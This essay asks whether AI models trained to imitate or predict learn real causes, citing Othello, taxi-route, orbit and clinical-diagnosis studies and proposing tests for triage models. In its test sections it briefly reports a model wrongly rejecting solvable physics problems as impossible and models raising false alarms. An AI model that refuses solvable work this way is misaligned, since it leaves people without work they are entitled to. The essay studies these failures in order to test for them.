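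The argument concerns accuracy over a great many texts, since a model could do fairly well on one novel by naming the least likely suspect. It is strongest as a claim about how much a model would have to store. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 stretches of street, which gives almost 21 million combinations of starting point and destination. A model that had to predict taxi routes for all of them could store each route, but it would need far less space to store the map and a method for finding short paths. The map also shaped the routes that the model has to predict. At some level of accuracy, then, the most compact way to predict behavior should be to represent whatever produced it.

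In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever also disputed the claim that a model trained to predict people's words can't outperform people. More recently, he has stressed that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, 2025).

### Two causes that fit one record

Accurate prediction may not force a model to learn underlying causes, because different causes can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that 40% of the patients on a ward have low oxygen and are confused, 40% have neither problem, 10% have only low oxygen, and 10% are only confused. Low oxygen may be causing the confusion, or confused patients may be pulling off their oxygen masks. Either way, a patient with low oxygen has an 80% chance of being confused, so a model that assumes the wrong cause predicts as well as one that assumes the right cause.

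The difference appears only when somebody intervenes. If staff bring everyone's oxygen up to normal and keep it there, the share of confused patients falls to 20% in the first case and stays at 50% in the second. Data from a million more patients on the same ward would not help a model distinguish the two explanations, and neither is much simpler than the other.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that observations alone are almost never enough to identify all the causal relations among a set of variables.

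Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people chatting over it. The octopus handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help because it has only ever encountered the words. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, read this as an argument about causes in the world that are hidden behind the text. However, Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus fails, so their thought experiment doesn't show how much a real model could infer from billions of pages, some of which describe bears and sticks in detail.

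### A board inside a network

Researchers have tested this question in small worlds where they know the true causes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. They gave the network only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", without the rules or any mention of a board, and it learned to predict the next move.

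After a network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by using probes, small programs that predict some fact, here the contents of each square, from a network's internal activity. The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, while probes of an untrained network got about 26% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe might be working out the board by itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely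 removed this worry. It showed that the network codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With that coding, a very simple probe that only takes weighted sums got 99.6% of squares right.

Much of the board is also easy to guess from who played where, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the simple probe with a version of the board on which no disc ever flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that version and a perfect board, so the network must be tracking the flips.

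The most important evidence comes from interventions. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that the probe would read a different disc on one square, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 positions. The network's predictions, judged by the altered board, averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. The board representation therefore helps produce the predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

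However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly computed the legal moves before it had computed the complete board. It may have learned simpler rules for nearly full boards in addition to tracking the board.

Othello is also a favorable case because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas a triage record doesn't determine whether a patient's face was grey. Because the moves were random, there was no player's reasoning behind them for Othello-GPT to learn.

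### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues doubt that a high rate of legal moves shows much about what a model has learned. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, given its starting point, destination and turns so far. Some networks learned from the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random wandering. All of them did well on ordinary trips. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

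The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, there was some chance that a random legal turn would replace the network's choice, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of trips that the networks completed without an impossible turn:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
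| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Judged on the four abilities, the first network handled ordinary cases very well but could barely adapt. A driver with a map would have little trouble with a detour at one turn in a hundred.

Another test took two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead, and checked whether the network allowed the same onward routes after both, as it should. The network trained on shortest routes scored 10% and the one trained on random wandering scored 50%. The researchers drew the map implied by the second network's trips and found streets that pointed in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. They concluded that even this network was far from having learned the map.

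Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the networks' internal activity and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random wandering. From its activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to move the taxi, in effect, to another intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection in 93% of 200 tests, but never did so without the edit.

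That network had a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and the pattern for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. A pattern for the wrong intersection can then become dominant and produce an impossible turn. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern, the share of trips without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

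The network trained on shortest routes was another matter. Only 12.7% of intersections passed the same test, and only 17.1% did for the network trained with altered distances. Both had learned a kind of compass that pointed toward the destination, which is apparently enough for ordinary trips. (The gap depends partly on the measure. A probe by Vafa and colleagues had identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% of examples even for the first network.)

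This is a particular problem for learning from experts, because expert routes are the shortest ones and show few of the ways that streets connect. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately. The random dataset was also much larger, with about 20 million games compared with little more than 100,000, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

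### Ellipses and gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity, which explains them, without being taught it. They trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it already represented the quantities in Newton's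 law, a few examples should have been enough.

The network's force predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions. It found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. When the researchers instead gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

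The test was somewhat harsh, because an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. In Newton's theory, a light planet and a heavier one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the first network received its data. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added some noise to the positions during training. They also varied how many past positions a network could use:

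| Past positions available | How well probes could read the ellipse (R²) | How well probes could read the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network shown a long history of a planet's positions fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. Another network, trained on the same kind of orbits but shown only two positions, which together give the planet's location and velocity, represented the force on the planet.

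The network that represented the ellipse also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. In this experiment, selecting the most accurate model would have meant choosing the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike those in training, but they didn't test this. Probes also show only that a network contains information, not that it uses it.

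### What robustness proves

Richens and Everitt prove a link between good decisions and causal knowledge, but they assume robustness to changes in the environment rather than accurate prediction. They consider an agent that makes a decision from some observations, in an environment where variables influence one another. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what changed. They prove that if the agent still makes the best possible decision after every such change, without further training, then for almost all such tasks one can use its decisions alone to reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly, among all those that influence the outcome.

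A hypothetical case shows how decisions can reveal this. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to isolate patients, and considers isolating an uninfected patient as bad as failing to isolate an infected one. The doctor should then isolate a patient when the probability of infection is above one half. If the usual infection rate is p and an experimenter deliberately infects a share q of the patients, the probability that a given patient is infected is q + (1 − q)p.

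1. We raise q and find that the doctor starts isolating patients when it reaches 0.375. Since 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, the doctor's decisions imply that p is 0.2.
2. We vaccinate everybody and repeat the test. The doctor now switches when q reaches about 0.444, which implies that p is 0.1.
3. The doctor therefore acts on the information that vaccination halves the infection rate, although we never asked about it.

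The doctor's decisions can fall slightly short of the best possible, but the reconstruction will then contain errors. For small shortfalls, these errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Some weak causal links may also be impossible to detect.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable that matters, and its decision must not affect the environment. The agent is also told what has changed, which makes its task easier than in real life. This strengthens the result, because an agent that coped without being told would need at least as much knowledge.

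Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. Here the world model is a set of probabilities, each for one action in one state leading to one particular next state. The proof again relies on choices. Offer a robot a choice between making a door open on more than half of its pushes and making it open on half or fewer, and its choice reveals something about how likely the door is to open. The error in any reconstructed probability P is at most

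√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one at goals of up to 101 steps must still encode P to within 0.1. In a simulation, the method recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

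Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to encode any of these probabilities. Behavioral cloning of triage decisions resembles this case, since the model assigns each patient one level and moves on. Their main proof applies to agents that can observe everything relevant, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't. Pursuing many goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. For example, an agent that pursues many goals may not need to know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other.

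Neither theorem shows that a model with a high score on familiar cases has learned causes. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had an excellent score but would not have met the conditions of either theorem. The theorems are about what an agent's decisions encode, and they don't show that the agent consults a causal model when it acts.

The first theorem also sets a limit on imitation. If whether low oxygen causes confusion can't be determined from a ward's records, no method of training on those records alone can guarantee a model that decides well after every change to the ward. The method would also need other data or a correct assumption about causes.

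### Learning to experiment by imitation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that systems trained only to fit observed data can learn only associations, whatever they are trained to optimize. Lampinen and colleagues reply that such data can include records of experiments. A scientific paper, for example, still provides experimental evidence to a reader who didn't run the experiment.

To test this, they built a simple world with five variables, A to E, which affected one another differently in each round. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see what happened. It then received a target, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to pursue it. The researchers trained a network on these demonstrations by behavioral cloning, but left out every round in which D had any effect on E.

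They tested it in rounds where changing D was the best way to raise E. The network experimented with the variables, detected the new link and used it to get close to the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or choosing by correlation. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each round, and the network experimented correctly on combinations that had not appeared in training.

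The network had copied a method for finding causes that still worked when the causes were new. The models that imitated the blindfolded demonstrators similarly learned how to find a hole for the peg. But the network had to be able to experiment during the test, because observation alone was not enough. Its world was also tiny and had no feedback loops.

Explanations also helped Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Lampinen and colleagues gave it four worked examples of a puzzle about objects that differ in color, shape and texture. Only one feature counts, and the solver has to experiment to find out which. In the examples, the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could solve new puzzles in which the third feature counted, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

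### When prediction is good evidence of causes

Good prediction is stronger evidence that a model has learned underlying causes when the record it learned from is varied. The taxi networks suggest that the useful variety comes from people acting for different reasons or for no reason. Ten years of triage records from nurses who follow the same guidelines cover many patients but contain few departures from normal practice, much like a large collection of shortest routes.

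The pressure to learn causes is also stronger when the record includes interventions and their results. An entry showing that a patient's confusion cleared within ten minutes of a nurse giving oxygen is better evidence of causes than many entries with only the first readings. Knowing why the nurse acted helps, because nurses don't choose patients for oxygen at random.

The third condition is pressure to compress, meaning that the model doesn't have room to store the cases or a long list of special rules. Othello-GPT was under this pressure because there are far too many games to memorize. But compression keeps only what helps with the predictions a model has to make. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. Limiting the orbit network to two past positions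 pushed it toward forces, but only because two positions happen to be enough for Newton's law, and someone who didn't already know the law would have had no reason to choose two.

A large language model meets these conditions much better than a triage model does. Its training text covers a wide range of situations and includes many reports of what people tried, what happened and why they thought it happened. Training on outcomes, which goes beyond imitation, adds the results of the model's own actions. So it is reasonable to expect a language model to represent many real causes, particularly those that people have often written about. There is much less reason to expect this for a skill that experts rarely explain and always perform in the same way.

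## What tests can tell captured competence from surface imitation?

A hospital has to test whether its triage model can do more than reproduce common patterns before an epidemic arrives. The usual test, agreement with nurses on a random sample of past patients, is a poor one for this purpose.

Suppose 5% of patients are unusual in some way, and two models agree with experienced nurses at these rates:

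| | Ordinary patients | Unusual patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| Model B | 95.5% | 88% | 95.1% |

Suppose 95% of patients are typical and 5% are unusual. Model A agrees with the nurses on 98% of the typical patients and 40% of the unusual ones, while model B agrees on 95.5% and 88%. Both models agree with the nurses on about 95.1% of patients overall, although model A disagrees with them about most of the unusual ones.

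Scoring the unusual patients separately would reveal this, but a random sample of 200 contains only about ten of them. Ten might be enough to show that A is worse than B, because the gap is so large. But to measure B's 88% to within five points, the hospital would need about 160 unusual patients, which means sampling about 3,200 in total. The ten would also be unusual in different ways, with perhaps one case of each kind. Testers therefore have to search for unusual cases or create them.

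### Fluent answers

The hospital could instead ask people to judge the model's answers, but people are easily impressed by style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small language models on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

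But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one learning algorithm improved on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question improved a lot on that type and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. So imitation taught real ability where the training examples covered the task well, and mostly style elsewhere. These models are long out of date, and the raters were not specialists. But the study shows why testers should measure particular abilities instead of asking which answer seems better.

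Specialist judges can also be misled. The sociologist Harry Collins spent so long among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves that he could essentially pass as one of them, according to Physics World's *spot the physicist*. He and Robert Evans call this fluency in a field's language interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to the field's work.

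Collins tests interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge who doesn't know which is which asks open-ended questions of a practitioner and someone who has only learned to talk like one. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes a version in which judges couldn't tell color-blind people from people with normal color vision by talking to them about color. Color-blind people hear others talk about color all their lives, but that doesn't let them tell a red wire from a green one.

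A language model has learned from an enormous amount of expert talk, so it could pass such a game without being able to do the work. The line between the two kinds of expertise isn't always clear, and *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) finds inconsistencies in how Collins and Evans draw it. In jobs that consist mainly of writing or calculating, a good answer may itself be a contribution, but a triage nurse also has to look at the patient.

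Exams written for people can also be unreliable tests of models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few exam questions can test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every example. If a model's misunderstandings don't follow human patterns, it can answer the exam questions correctly and still not understand the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

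They asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had the models use the concepts that they had defined correctly:

- The models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions.
- They also failed 40% of the time when they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.
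- They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were shown, where guessing would get half wrong.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't test a human comparison group. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful, because a nurse who can explain what makes a patient urgent should also be able to say what would make the same patient less urgent.

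### One test for each way of failing

A copy can fall short in several ways, and no single test will catch them all. The hospital could use these seven:

| Way of failing | Test |
|---|---|
| The model works only in familiar conditions | Change the setting: present patients with a disease that is not in the record |
| It relies on the wrong cues | Edit one cue: present the same patient twice with one detail altered |
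| It doesn't notice when something is wrong | Plant an anomaly: swap two patients' readings, or simulate a faulty oxygen sensor |
| It follows old practice after a change | Change a rule or goal: require a second oxygen reading for every cough |
| It can use only information that others have collected | Hide most of the form and let the model choose what to ask or measure |
| It can't recognize a bad decision | Show it past decisions, some with a planted flaw, and ask for criticism |
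| It doesn't know when it is likely to be wrong | Let it hand some patients over to a nurse |

### Changing the setting or a single cue

If a model still works after the setting changes, it must be using something that holds in the new setting. Failure means it depended on the old conditions, as the taxi networks did when they couldn't handle detours.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 63 physics problems that required deriving published results and 43 that asked what would follow if the theoretical conditions were different. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the first set and, without access to outside sources, between 19% and 74% of the second. Because the two sets contained different problems, the scores don't show how much the changed conditions hurt any model. But the scores varied far more on the second set, which suggests that testing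 models on known results hides large differences between them.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. Many contributors changed some details of a calculation they had published, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One black hole problem is set in four spacetime dimensions, while the closest published solution is for five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found that solution online and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem.

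A surface imitator can pass if the new setting resembles one it already knows. A language model might handle an invented respiratory epidemic by recalling what hospitals did in 2020. A nurse might reasonably do the same, but the test would then show little about how either would cope without a precedent. In the physics tests, the researchers found that cutting off internet access changed the models' accuracy little on average, and they infer that the models have memorized large parts of the literature.

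Editing a single cue shows whether a decision depends on it. If a patient's oxygen reading falls from 97% to 88%, the triage level should usually change, but it shouldn't change if the form lists the same symptoms in a different order. Testers need both kinds of edit because a model that ignores oxygen will pass every reordering test while failing every oxygen test, for an average of 50% across the two kinds.

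A model can pass tests based on simple edits by learning how much weight nurses usually give each reading, without learning when that weight should change. A better test edits the context. For example, the model should rate the same slightly low blood pressure as more concerning if the form describes a patient who never exercises than if it describes a marathon runner. Testers also have to avoid creating patients who couldn't exist, since a strange answer about an impossible patient is little evidence of how the model handles real ones.

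### Planting anomalies and changing the rules

A model that flags a planted anomaly must have some expectation that the case violates. If it assigns a level as usual, it either missed the problem or had no way to report it. But a simple filter that flags any improbable number would catch a pulse of 700. Harder tests use readings that are each plausible but don't belong together, or a series of patients who are odd only as a group, like the coughing patients at the start of the hypothetical epidemic.

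Testers also have to count false alarms, because a model that flags everything will find every anomaly. Suppose 1% of forms contain a fault, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 forms, it flags 90 that are faulty and 495 that aren't. Fewer than one alarm in six is real, so staff may start ignoring the alarms.

Current models also raise false alarms. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two of the physics problems as impossible, but it solved both when it had access. None of the five systems solved a problem that asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues included this problem because researchers often have to work from slightly imprecise data and bend some rules, but they admit that its solution plays on the wording of the question.

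Changing a rule tests whether a model can set aside its usual behavior. A triage model built only by behavioral cloning will normally fail this test because its input has no place for a new instruction. Language models can read instructions, but they can still follow habit or a familiar source instead. In one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It didn't make this mistake when it had no internet access.

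A model may pass a simple version of this test by matching words. If a new rule requires a second oxygen reading after an hour for every patient with a cough, the model can look for "cough" on the form. The test should therefore include a patient who is coughing because food is stuck in their throat and who can't wait an hour. Testers should also withdraw the rule later to see whether the model stops applying it.

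### Making the model ask

Most medical tests give the model a summary in which someone has already decided which findings matter. In Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, objected that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary".

In October 2026, King and his colleagues published a study in *Science* in which their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of doctors had to find the information themselves. An earlier version, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the procedure for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

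1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case file but reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. A request for "blood work" is too vague.
3. If the original file doesn't contain the requested result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one. The researchers had first used "not available", but this hinted that the question was off track.
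4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis. Another model compares it with the published diagnosis, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and found eight that might be inappropriate, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), reports these results for the 304 hard cases:

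| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO using GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Doctors without reference materials got about 22% right. On 325 cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored about 80% and the doctors about 47%.

The cost of tests matters because a system that orders every available test could find many diseases without knowing what to look for. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who watches the cost. GPT-5 alone was nearly as accurate as MAI-DxO but needed much more expensive tests.

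In one case, a patient kept falling and had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to a past stomach operation and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

A system that passes this kind of test can recognize what it needs to find out. One that fails may still be good at interpreting findings that others have collected. A surface imitator could do quite well by asking the standard questions for each complaint, so the test needs patients like the one with scurvy, for whom an unusual question matters.

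The comparison with doctors was less fair than the comparison between systems. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were not specialists working together, as they might for such difficult patients. The cases had also been published, so a model might have read some of them in training. The researchers therefore set aside the 56 most recent cases for a separate test in the 2025 version. The models had also received further training after learning to imitate text, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone taught them to ask good questions.

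### Criticizing and handing over

A model that can find a planted flaw in a past decision and identify which patients it would harm has learned something about what the decision was meant to achieve, and could help staff revise a practice. A model that fails this test may still make good decisions but would be little help in finding mistakes. A model can easily appear to pass by giving general advice, such as repeating the vital signs, which sounds sensible for almost any patient. The hospital should therefore include sound decisions among the flawed ones and give credit only when the model identifies the actual flaw.

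A test can also use the model's own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or counterexample of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether it fit the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. This test doesn't need an expert to supply the right answers, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass it.

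Deferral matters most for a model with a known weakness. Suppose model A may refer 5% of its patients to a nurse. If it picks them at random, its agreement with the nurses on the rest stays at 95.1%. If it picks out all the unusual patients, agreement on the rest rises to 98%, compared with 95.5% for model B on the same patients. A model that can't adapt to unusual patients may therefore still be useful if it can identify them and defer to a nurse.

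A model that refers some patients to a doctor fails the test if those patients are no harder for it than the ones it keeps, whatever its reported confidence. But a model could seem to know its limits by copying which patients nurses referred. Those patients were hard for nurses, and different ones may be hard for the model. For example, a nurse may find a snakebite easy to classify, but the model may struggle with one if its training records contain none. A good test includes such patients and limits how many the model may refer.

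The hospital should give its nurses the same tests, because experts miss things too, as the radiologists missed the gorilla. It should also keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, because a planted anomaly becomes another ordinary case once developers can train on it. Developers could run the tests on the same model before and after outcome training to separate the effects of imitation from those of later training.

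### When the model is better than the experts

Testers also need to know which answers are right, and they often rely on experts for this. Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure while the model makes more mistakes than they do. Once it makes fewer, every expert mistake it avoids counts against it.

Suppose about a third of the hospital's triage decisions were wrong, as in the American data on triage errors. A model that never made a mistake would agree with the nurses only about two-thirds of the time, while one that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would agree every time. The same problem arises when language models learn popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls an answer an imitative falsehood if it is false but likely given the model's training text.

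The physics study shows that a model's correct answers can be marked wrong because the answer key contains errors. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with internet access and 46 without it. The average cost was under $3 per problem, while a world expert would typically need up to about a day for each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) similarly reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

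Checking only the disagreements misses any mistake that a physicist and the model share. Shared mistakes are more likely if the physicist used AI to solve the problem, as some contributors did. A fairer check would also re-examine a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

The best replacement for expert agreement is a direct check of the answer, where one exists. People can run a program, recalculate a number or have software verify a proof. Microsoft's researchers scored both the doctors and the AI systems against the diagnosis published with each case. This allowed a system to score higher than the doctors, which would have been impossible if the doctors' answers had been the answer key.

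When nobody can check an answer directly, experts can still compare two answers and the arguments for them without knowing who gave which, much as MYCIN's evaluators did. Recognizing a good argument is often easier than coming up with one, but judges who don't know the subject or don't take enough time can be misled, as Gudibande's crowd workers were.

Triage is harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened if a patient had been given a different triage level. A hospital could randomly assign some shifts to use the model's advice, with nurses free to overrule it, and compare how patients fared. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO's triage of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to 字母榜, the researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. Unless they also track what happens to the patients, the trial will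 mainly measure agreement with doctors again.

Some parts of expertise can't be tested against an answer key. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists have to choose which problems to work on, and to find a simpler but equally interesting one when the first proves too hard. In their experience, current AI systems don't readily change direction like this, and they dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting when asked to propose new problems. The researchers couldn't quantify these impressions, and they acknowledge that others may have had different experiences. Physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem interesting, so a test of this ability would for now have to rely on expert opinion.

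## Does a model trained on past practice resist its revision?

Training a model on past decisions, or scoring it against them, rewards it for keeping to past practice. Unless somebody intervenes, the model will keep recommending a practice after experts have found good reason to abandon it, as they fairly often do in medicine.

### A treatment that didn't work

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) gives the history of one abandoned treatment, compression stockings for stroke patients. In the late 19th century, German physicians noticed that clots in veins near the skin disappeared under compression bandages. Doctors were using compression stockings by the 1930s, and they became common after a trial published in 2000. National guidelines recommended them to prevent deep-vein clots in stroke patients, although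 there was little trial evidence from people who had just had a stroke.

A 2009 trial supplied that evidence. About 2,500 patients received routine care within a week of a stroke, and half of them, chosen at random, also wore thigh-length stockings. Clots formed in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adverse events affected 5% of the patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

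Herrera-Perez and colleagues call this a medical reversal, meaning that a trial finds an established practice no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials in three leading journals, or 13%. Of those trials, 1,373 tested new practices, so reversals made up 24% of the trials of established ones. Researchers probably tend to test practices they already doubt, so the 24% may overstate the share of all established practices that would be reversed if tested. Systematic reviews confirmed only about half of the reversals. For the rest, reviews were inconclusive or hadn't been done.

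Most revisions are less dramatic. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between editions of clinical guidelines. Of these, 541 added a recommendation and only 148 removed or replaced one. Many of the others changed a dose, a threshold or the group of patients covered.

### Old decisions outvote new ones

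Behavioral cloning penalizes any departure from the recorded decisions, even an improvement. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with a mild cough each month, and for ten years its nurses assign them all to triage level 4. Then the nurses learn of a new disease and start assigning these patients to level 3. A year later, the record contains 12,000 old decisions and 1,200 new ones. A model retrained on all of them gives level 3 a probability of about 9%. If it always recommends the most probable level, its advice won't change until the new decisions outnumber the old, ten years after the nurses changed their practice.

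Engineers can avoid this by dropping the old decisions or giving the model the date as an input. But somebody has to tell them that the nurses changed their practice on purpose and which records the change affects, because the old decisions about sprained ankles are still good. Discarding too much can also make the model less robust. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of hospital data in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating a model with recent data only.

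### Results that nobody sees

If patients' outcomes were added to the record, a model could learn which decisions turned out badly, but the record would still lack the outcomes of actions nobody took. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Bail is a standard example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants learns the risk of people a judge already considered safe enough to release.

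The problem is worst where experts agree, because the record of a uniform practice reveals little about whether it works. If every stroke patient wears stockings and 10% get clots, the record contains no patients without stockings to compare them to. If a few go without, they probably differ from the rest in some way that made a doctor decide against stockings.

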